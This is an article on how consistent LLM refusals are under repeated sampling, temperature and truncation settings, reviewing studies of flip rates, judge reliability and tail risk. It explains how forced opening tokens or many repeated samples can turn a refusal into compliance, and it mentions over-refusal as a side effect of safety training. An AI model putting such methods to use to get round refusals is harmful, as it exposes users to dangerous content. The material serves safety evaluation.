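# How consistent model refusals are across repeated sampling and temperature settings

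## How sampling makes a refusal a matter of probability

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train chat models to answer most requests and turn down harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A refusal declines the harmful request or redirects away from it, compliance fulfills it, and a partial answer falls in between, such as a vague outline surrounded by warnings. Most systems draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so a model can refuse a harmful request and then comply when it receives the same request again.

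Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that safety benchmarks typically sample each prompt one to three times. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses most of the time.

### From scores to a sampled answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The conversion uses the softmax function, here in the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives:

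P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The score of token v is z_v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Dividing by T changes the ratios between token probabilities but never which token ranks first. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens a and b is exp((z_a − z_b) / T), so a low temperature widens the top token's advantage and a high one narrows it. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

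As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely next token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and software such as the open-source serving program vLLM does this when the temperature is set to zero, according to vLLM's *sampling params*. In theory, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but in practice the hardware and the way requests are grouped cause some variation.

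A seed is the number that determines the random draws in a sampling run. Changing the seed gives a new draw from the same distribution of answers, whereas changing the temperature changes the distribution. An experiment that varies only the seed therefore measures how much answers vary by chance when their probabilities stay fixed.

Operators rarely sample from the whole vocabulary. Holtzman et al. (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the distributions of language models have an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens that spoils the text if it isn't removed. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*.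 It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, a top token at 80% sets a floor of 8%, and a top token at 5% sets a floor of 0.5%, so the pool grows when probability is spread across many tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can choose all these settings.

### Why the opening largely settles the answer

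An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each drawn separately, but most of the risk that a refusal will fail comes at the start, because refusals open with stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

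Newer models show the same pattern. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with the token "I", but only 1.7% of its other answers. By their count, fewer than one in a thousand answers that began with any other token were refusals. They identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals with unusual wording, so the true link between the first token and refusal is probably somewhat weaker.

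Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening words that refusals share influence the rest of the answer or only reflect a decision the model has already made. They forced these openings on base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no forced opening, 14.4% when its answer had to start with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead forced the safety-trained models to start with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

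They attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals never begin with half a harmful answer and then stop, so the model gets no practice in stopping partway through one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises answers that the model itself generates, does not provide that practice either, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the model has little to learn from them and training mostly changes its predictions at the first few positions.

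When a sampled answer misses the usual refusal opening, the model is therefore continuing from text that safety training barely covered, though it may still refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals to a set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of sampled answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those still matched a known refusal opening.

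Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, observed that two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, nearly always begin with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. Still, forcing a single safety-related token such as "Safety" at the start of the reasoning cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which examined the same two models among others, reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models the internal signal for refusal drops in the last few tokens of the reasoning. Developers can also move the decision deliberately. The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request first and then commit to an explicit decision token, and the effects of training are concentrated around that token instead of the first word.

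### A worked example

Suppose a single token somewhere in the response decides whether the model refuses or complies. Only two options for that token matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If the refusing option's logit is 4 higher, the softmax formula gives a compliance probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)), where T is the temperature.

| Temperature | Refusing option | Complying option | Complying option after top-p 0.95 |
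|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | removed |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | removed |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The model refuses in every row under greedy decoding. The chance of compliance grows more than three hundredfold between T = 0.5 and T = 2, although the model and the prompt stay the same.

The last column shows the effect of applying truncation after temperature. A top-p of 0.95 is a realistic choice, since Howard and colleagues list it among the default settings of Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. At T = 1 the refusing option has 98.2% of the probability, which exceeds 95%, so top-p removes the complying option. At T = 2 the refusing option has only 88.1%, so the complying option is needed to reach 95% and stays in. Compliance is impossible just below T = 1.36, and its probability jumps to about 5% just above that temperature. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 produces a similar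 jump at about T = 1.74.

Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after top-p. Temperature comes first in the common implementations that Nguyen and colleagues describe, and in another inference engine's documentation page, *Sampling parameters*. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the reverse, in which top-p selects the candidates and temperature then governs the choice among them. In that order, a top-p of 0.95 removes the complying option at every temperature, because the refusal already holds 98.2% of the unmodified distribution. At T = 2 and top-p 0.95, the chance of compliance is therefore 11.9% if the program applies temperature first and zero if it applies top-p first. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a different cutoff that also doesn't depend on temperature. It cuts where the raw scores fall most steeply relative to their range, and dividing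 all the scores by T does not move that point.

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and a high temperature raises the probability of nonsensical tokens as well as that of a token that begins a compliant answer. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the expected next word in a sentence about rainbows is "light", and its probability falls from 98.3% at T = 1 to 34.4% at T = 3. The sensible alternative "sunlight" rises from 1.3% to only 8.1%, and most of the remaining probability is spread over many other tokens. Untruncated sampling at high temperature may therefore replace a refusal with gibberish, which is of little use to someone who wants a harmful answer. Truncation removes the nonsensical tokens and can leave one that begins a coherent, compliant answer.

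### From one try to many

The compliance probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt, under stated settings, complies with a harmful request. (The p in top-p is an unrelated setting.) Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define a per-prompt risk of harmful output in the same way. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in principle one could compute p exactly by adding up the probabilities of all compliant answers, but nobody can list them all. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this method to refusals but adds up only the probabilities of a fixed list of short phrases, such as "I cannot", so it misses refusals worded differently. The usual alternative is to estimate p by sampling many answers and counting how many comply.

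If one try complies with probability p, it fails to comply with probability 1 − p. For N independent tries, all fail to comply with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one compliance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the worked example, each try has a 1.8% chance of avoiding a refusal at T = 1 with no truncation. The chance of at least one non-refusal is therefore about 17% in 10 tries and 84% in 100, and it passes 50% on the 39th try. At T = 2, it is about 72% in 10 tries.

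The expected number of harmful answers is easy to confuse with the chance of getting at least one. Angell and colleagues illustrate the danger of rare events with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. In a footnote, they approximate the formula's result as 1, which is the average number of harmful answers per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

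The formula also assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the probability for a single prompt. Broadwater treats independence as a working approximation, since answers from a live service may share conditions on the server. To see why p must belong to a single prompt, suppose half of a set of prompts never yield compliance and the other half yield it 3.6% of the time. The average is again 1.8%, but after 100 tries per prompt only about 49% of the prompts will have produced a compliant answer, compared with the 84% the formula gives for p = 1.8%.

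### Usual decision, flips and tail

Researchers use repeated answers to study three things: what the model usually does with a prompt, how often its decision changes, and how likely the rare compliant answer is. The usual decision is the most common label among the repeats. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across repeats. The tail is the set of improbable answers in the model's output distribution, including the rare compliant answers to requests it usually refuses. If refusal and compliance are the only labels and the model refuses with probability p on each independent try, the chance that N tries disagree is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For any p between 0 and 1, this chance rises with N, even when the usual decision and the probability of a compliant answer on each try stay the same.

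| Compliance probability | Usual decision | Chance that 20 tries disagree | Chance of at least one compliance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | refusal | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 1.8% | refusal | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | refusal | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | compliance | 18% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote gives the same result for the top three rows. Counting flips makes the prompt at 99% look steadier than the prompt at 1.8%, even though the model almost always complies with the 99% prompt. Flip rates also grow with the number of repeats. At 1.8%, five tries give mixed results 9% of the time and twenty tries do so 30% of the time, so flip rates aren't directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of repeats.

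Rare failures are hard to detect with only a few repeated samples. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for a prompt that shows no failure in five answers and at least one in a separate run of 150. A prompt with a 1.8% probability of compliance would meet that definition about 85% of the time.

### Judges and over-refusal

All these figures depend on how a judge, either a model or a person, labels the answers. Studies set up their judges differently, so a 2% rate in one does not measure the same thing as a 2% rate in another. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, labels answers as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Angell and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 and count 0.75 or more as harmful. Broadwater counts every answer that is not both safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish.

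Judge models also make mistakes. Two that Larsen compared on about 35,000 answers gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 had produced five identical answers, yet one of the judges gave mixed labels to nine of these sets, creating flips where the text had not changed. Howard and colleagues checked a panel of three judge models against three of the paper's authors, and the panel matched the human majority on 45 of 50 answers. In all five mismatches, the panel labeled the answer a refusal and most of the humans did not. Errors of this size have little effect on estimates of a model's usual decision, but they can badly distort estimates of rare outcomes. If the true probability of compliance is one in ten thousand, a judge that wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as compliant will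 record about ten false compliances for every real one.

A model can also be stable but useless. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's answers that carry its most common label, so a model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.0, never flip and have no compliant tail. Pushing a model towards refusal tends to increase over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. *First Token Matters* reports that the training method SafePath cut one reasoning model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions, from 37.3% to 2.6%. SafePath also raised the model's score on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, from 5.2% to 74.8%.

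## The same 876 harmful prompts asked twenty times

The most direct way to measure flips is to send many harmful prompts to several models repeatedly and label every answer. Larsen did this in a study published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. The study covers four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These are small by current standards, and larger models may behave differently.

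### Prompts, settings and labels

Of the 876 prompts, 491 come from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and the other 385 come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Larsen used the plain requests, without the added text that attackers use to get past a refusal. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). This gave 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 answers in total. Top-k and top-p were off, so at T = 1 the models sampled from their full, unmodified distributions. Answers were limited to 512 tokens.

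Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each answer from all four models as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and the comparisons between models use its labels. Llama 3.1 70B was a second judge for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5.

For a prompt with N answers, Larsen's stability index, in full the Safety Stability Index (SSI), is:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, compliant answers) / N

One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant answers. The largest count is 11 out of 20, so the index is 0.55. A request for harmful instructions scored 0.45, with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, so that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers share a label. The flip rate is stricter, because one answer that differs from the other 19 counts as a flip.

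### Flip rates by model and temperature

The last column of this table uses all 20 answers to each prompt. The other columns use the five answers at one temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
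| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The headline range of 18 to 28% comes from the last column. It is higher than the others partly because a disagreement is more likely among 20 answers than among five, and because it mixes temperatures. Operators usually run a model at one temperature, so the single-temperature columns are closer to what a user would see. The flips at T = 0, where the answers should be identical, come partly from small numerical differences in the hardware.

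Raising the temperature mainly makes more prompts flip, and has little effect on how evenly the answers to a flipping prompt split. The mean SSI within a temperature falls from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1, so the share of answers that depart from their prompt's usual label rises from 2.3% to 5.8%. Dividing those shares by the flip rates gives about 1.5 such answers out of five per flipping prompt at both temperatures. The overall effect of temperature is statistically significant in Larsen's test (p < 0.001) but small, with a Kendall's W of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most prompts get the same label at every temperature.

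The Qwen 3 figures need extra caution because Larsen may have left the model's reasoning mode on. According to Qwen's *Quickstart*, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers unless the user turns that off. Larsen used the default prompt format and does not mention turning it off. Larsen also stopped answers at 512 tokens, while the example code in *Quickstart* allows 32,768, and included greedy decoding, which *Quickstart* warns against in this mode because it can cause endless repetition. If reasoning was on, many answers may have ended before the model reached a decision, and the judge would have labeled unfinished reasoning. That could help explain why Qwen 3 has both the highest flip rate at T = 0 and the flattest rise as temperature increases.

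### Why compliance was lowest at T = 1

Compliance did not rise along with the flips. It was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen's label shares for each model imply an average compliance rate of about 6% across all temperatures, roughly twice as high.

Larsen's explanation is that sampling at T = 1 produced less coherent text, which failed to engage with the harmful request. This is plausible because, with truncation off, the model could still sample the improbable tokens that usually make text incoherent. However, the judge had no label for incoherent answers, and Larsen did not count them.

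The drop could also occur without any gibberish. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the model's options more even, so a prompt that gets compliance under greedy decoding will sometimes get a refusal or a partial answer at T = 1. If these outnumber the new compliant answers to prompts that the model usually refuses, average compliance falls while flips become more common.

Either way, the result weakens Larsen's advice to use low temperatures where safety matters, because greedy decoding gave the most repeatable decisions in this study but also more compliance than sampling at T = 1.

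### Copyright requests and the mix of prompts

The prompts had no category labels, so Larsen sorted them into 12 categories by matching keywords in their text. That left 292 prompts without a category. The results for four of the categories differ widely:

| Category | Prompts | Mean SSI | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
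| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, but a sample that small is compatible with a true instability rate as high as 18%.

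The category figures are also hard to reconcile with the totals. The first three rows imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total Larsen reports for any one model is 14.3%, or 125 prompts. Some prompts may have matched the keywords of several categories, or the figures may combine several models. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gap between copyright and self-harm is too wide to be explained by this discrepancy alone.

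Part of the copyright instability probably comes from the labeling. Larsen's judge decided whether an answer gave substantive help, so it could count an invented song lyric as compliance. Mazeika and colleagues score copyright requests with a hashing-based classifier that checks whether the output contains the protected text. By that measure, seven Llama 2, Vicuna and Baichuan 2 models reproduced the text for 0 to 9% of the plain copyright requests.

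Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept six models' HarmBench answers fixed and worded the judge's instructions in 12 ways. The share of copyright answers labeled harmful varied by up to 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Larsen never changed the judge's instructions, so this effect cannot by itself have caused flips. But it suggests that many copyright answers are close to the boundary between labels, where small differences in an answer's text can change its label.

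Copyright prompts are only 13% of the set, though, so they cannot account for all the flips. Even if all 112 had flipped on every model, about 14% of the remaining prompts would still have flipped on average.

Other features of a prompt predict instability only weakly. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18 with the SSI), and prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Larsen found that prompts the models complied with more often tend to have a lower SSI, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70 depending on the model, and interprets this as a sign that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because most prompts get only refusals and score a perfect 1.0, so any prompt with some compliance scores lower unless all its answers comply.

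The choice of prompts limits the results in two more ways. Larsen removed prompts with nearly identical text, but Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench. Many of the 491 AdvBench prompts therefore ask for the same thing in different words, so the true uncertainty is wider than Larsen's confidence intervals, such as 24.4 to 30.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Also, 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests refer to an accompanying passage, such as a voter's personal details, but Larsen describes the prompts as the request alone. Without the passage, a model might ask for the missing details or write something generic, and a judge could reasonably call either response a partial answer.

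### Few flips run from refusal to full compliance

Many safety benchmarks use two labels instead of three, so Larsen recalculated the flip rates without a separate label for partial answers. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the mean flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%.

Together, these three figures reveal which labels the flips involved:

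- Merging partial answers with refusals removes the prompts that drew only those two labels. They make up 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5% of all prompts.
- Merging partial answers with compliance removes the prompts that drew only partial and compliant answers, which are 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1%.
- The remaining 4.3%, or about 38 prompts per model, drew at least one refusal and at least one compliant answer.

By the study's labels, models switched fully between refusal and compliance on only about one prompt in 23. The other flips are often changes in how much the model hedges, though they still matter because a partial answer can contain harmful information. Larsen's abstract nevertheless describes the 18 to 28% as prompts that a model refuses in some configurations and complies with in others, and Broadwater cites the study as evidence that models frequently alternate between refusal and compliance.

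### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

Most of the 89.1% agreement between the two judges is on refusals, which made up 87% of the Llama judge's labels and 80% of Claude's. Labels assigned at random in each judge's proportions would already match 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this baseline:

(0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how far raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can differ. When the researchers translated answers about violence and similar harms into five languages, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 94.6% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.37.

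Agreement on compliance is much weaker than agreement overall. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one of Larsen's judges labeled compliant, both judges labeled only 1,417 (41%) that way. Claude labeled 940 answers compliant that the Llama judge labeled refusals, while the reverse happened six times. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a similar contrast with two other judges and 21 models. The correlation between those judges was 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. Their disagreements were concentrated on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

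A judge creates false flips when it labels similar answers differently, which a consistently strict or lenient judge does not do. To test for this, Larsen kept only the answers that both judges had labeled alike, and the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against treating the 9.3-point drop as the amount of judge noise, because the filter can keep errors that both judges share and discard real variation in borderline answers. The filter also leaves fewer answers per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

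When a model gives identical answers to a prompt, any change of label must come from the judge. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 643 prompts, and Claude's labels were mixed for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, and Claude's labels were mixed for 9, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge. If Claude was equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other prompts, judge noise alone would produce about 51 of the 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of 45.

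Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were random draws too. That setting is known to make judges less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports about 86% self-consistency for a judge at T = 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at T = 0 but as little as 70% at T = 1. Claude was more consistent on Larsen's identical answers. Across all temperatures, it gave different labels to the two answers in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5.

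Random labeling by the judge is also unlikely to explain most of the flips at higher temperatures. The Llama judge ran at T = 0 and still produced a flip rate of 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.3% when Claude was the judge. Larsen had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

### How many samples are enough

Larsen also asked how many answers an evaluator needs per prompt. Using the Llama judge's labels for Llama 3.1 8B's answers, Larsen repeatedly drew a few of each prompt's labels at random and checked whether their majority matched the majority of the full set.

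| Answers drawn | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

With all temperatures pooled, five answers reached 96.3% and ten reached 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

These percentages are somewhat inflated because the drawn answers are part of the set they are compared with. At a single temperature the full set has only five answers, so drawing all five always gives 100% agreement. Larsen's advice that T = 1 needs all five seeds to pass 97% depends on this guaranteed agreement. A new set of five answers could have a different majority.

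The average also includes the 68% of prompts whose label never changed, where a single answer always matches the majority label. All the errors fall on the other 32%, where a single answer differs from the majority label about 23% of the time.

A larger problem is that the majority label is the wrong thing to estimate if the concern is rare compliance. Suppose a prompt draws 18 refusals and 2 compliant answers. Its SSI is 0.9, so it counts as stable. Three answers drawn at random from the 20 will give the correct majority label, refusal, 98.4% of the time, but 72% of the time they will include no compliant answer. If the true probability of compliance is 10%, sending the prompt ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one compliant answer.

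Larsen estimates how many queries it takes to get a first compliant answer. The expected number is 1/p, where p is the probability that a model complies with a given prompt, estimated from the 20 answers. The median is two queries, and 69% of the cases need five or fewer. But the calculation covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations that produced at least one compliant answer. For the other 87%, the estimate of p is zero, so 1/p is undefined.

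This selection favors prompts that were easy from the start. The two-label flip rates suggest that, of the 454 cases, about 55 drew compliance all 20 times, about 250 drew a mixture of compliant and partial answers, and only about 150, a third, ever drew a refusal. The median of two therefore mostly describes requests that the models never refused outright, and is a poor measure of how long a typical refusal holds up.

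Twenty answers are also too few to measure a low compliance probability. The smallest estimate above zero is one in 20, so the method's estimate of the average number of queries needed never exceeds 20. A prompt with a true compliance probability of 1% at every setting should take 100 queries on average to get a compliant answer. It has an 18% chance of producing at least one among the 20, in which case the method estimates 20 queries or fewer. Otherwise the calculation excludes the prompt. An evaluator would need about 300 answers at fixed settings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant answer to such a prompt, and studies of rarer compliance use thousands.

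## Up to 100 repeats per prompt, and what counts as a failure

Larsen collected 20 answers per prompt, but only five at each of four temperatures. In a February 2026 study, Broadwater collected up to 100 answers per prompt at a single temperature. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, adapts a practice from reliability engineering, where electronic parts are exposed to heat, high voltage or vibration to reveal weaknesses sooner than normal use would. The equivalent stresses for a language model are a higher sampling temperature or small changes to the prompt. A model does not wear out, so "accelerated" means only that evidence of failures builds up faster than in ordinary testing.

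Broadwater treats each answer as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability of each. The probability that an answer fails in any way the study counts, not only by complying, is p.

The main comparison used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that sorts risky requests into categories based on regulations and company policies. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations. The four models were GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI; GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from the same company; Qwen 2.5 7B; and Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each answered every prompt 100 times at T = 0, 50 times at T = 0.5 and 20 times at T = 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

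### Temperature had little effect on average failure rates

Broadwater first calibrated the method on Gemma with a separate set of prompts. The failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.

In the main comparison, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 changed little between T = 0 and T = 0.8, relative to their uncertainty. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% of answers to about 3% as temperature rose. Temperature therefore did not work as an accelerating stress, meaning one that makes failures more frequent, in this range. The choice of prompts mattered far more, with Gemma at T = 0 failing 5.5% of the time on the calibration prompts and 19.5% of the time on the main set.

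The conference version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), instead puts the main set at about 225 prompts and describes failures as rising with temperature in that set too. The figure of 90 prompts fits the data better, because 225 prompts would give 90,000 answers at T = 0 alone, more than the 72,620 judged answers Broadwater reports in total.

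The fall for GPT-OSS probably has little to do with safety. At T = 0, 6.1% of its answers were gibberish, while harmful answers and non-refusals together made up only 1.7%. Even if those had all disappeared by T = 0.8, most of the five-point drop would still have to come from fewer gibberish answers.

The gibberish may come from looping, a known weakness of reasoning models in which they get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on competition mathematics and found that all of them sometimes looped at low temperatures, and did so less as temperature rose. They did not test GPT-OSS, but Broadwater's judge counted repetitive nonsense as gibberish. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures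 of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid such loops, so the T = 0 result may overstate how often GPT-OSS fails in normal use.

A flat average can also hide changes for individual prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the average rate of harmful answers from Llama 2 chat models stayed about the same except at the highest temperatures. But the rate rose slightly for many prompts where it had been near zero, and fell for others.

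### Three definitions of failure

The judge gave each answer one of five labels: safe and coherent, harmful, non-refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harmful content. Broadwater then compared Gemma and GPT-OSS at T = 0 under three definitions of failure, all of which include the rare mixed answers.

| Answers that count as failures | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
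|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful or non-refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Harmful, non-refusal or gibberish | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Every row covers the same answers. Counting non-refusals adds 14.1 percentage points to Gemma's rate but only 0.5 to GPT-OSS's. Counting gibberish adds 6.1 points to GPT-OSS's rate and nothing to Gemma's. Gemma has the higher rate under every definition, but the size of the gap depends mostly on which definition is used.

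When a prompt has harmful intent, the judge's instructions allow the safe label only if the answer explicitly refuses, so the non-refusal label covers a wide range of answers. An answer that steers the user towards a lawful alternative without saying no counts as a failure, although it would count as a refusal in other studies. Partial help, such as a general framework for carrying out the harmful task, also counts as a failure.

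A follow-up from September 2026, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, offers some evidence on which kind is more common. One of its authors scored 200 answers from Gemma and Qwen 2.5 without seeing the judge's labels. Of the 77 answers the judge had labeled non-refusals, the author gave 57 the lowest safety score and 17 the highest. Six of the ten gibberish answers received the highest score. These results favor counting non-refusals as failures and leaving out gibberish, as the follow-up does. However, the sample included no answers from GPT-OSS, and only one person scored it.

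With that definition, the judge and the author agreed on 80% of the 200 answers (a kappa of 0.60). Errors of this size can distort a comparison between models even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The observed rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each model. For the main comparison, Broadwater reviewed 100 judged answers across the models, which is too few to measure the judge's error rates for each model.

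### What 100 repeats at temperature zero can measure

At T = 0, the 100 repeats can differ only because of small numerical differences in the hardware. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen3 model answered a harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at T = 0. It produced 80 different texts, but all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. If answers to harmful prompts diverge equally late, the model will nearly always make the same choice across repeats, because the opening usually determines whether it refuses. Reasoning models may vary more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how tiny rounding differences early in their reasoning can grow into different chains of thought.

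Broadwater's results also suggest that failures at T = 0 depend mostly on the prompt. In the conference version, each model answered each prompt three times at T = 0. The average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs never failed, so the other 18.3% must have failed in about 79% of their answers on average. But the conference version also reports 100 "unique" samples for every calibration prompt, even at T = 0. If that means 100 different texts, the answers varied much more than in the Thinking Machines experiment, but it may only mean 100 separate requests.

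Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows what repeats can contribute. For n independently chosen prompts with K answers each, the variance of the average failure rate is

(V + W / K) / n

V is the variance of the failure rate between prompts, and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. More repeats shrink only the W term. If greedy decoding is perfectly repeatable, W is zero, so 100 answers per prompt give no more information than one.

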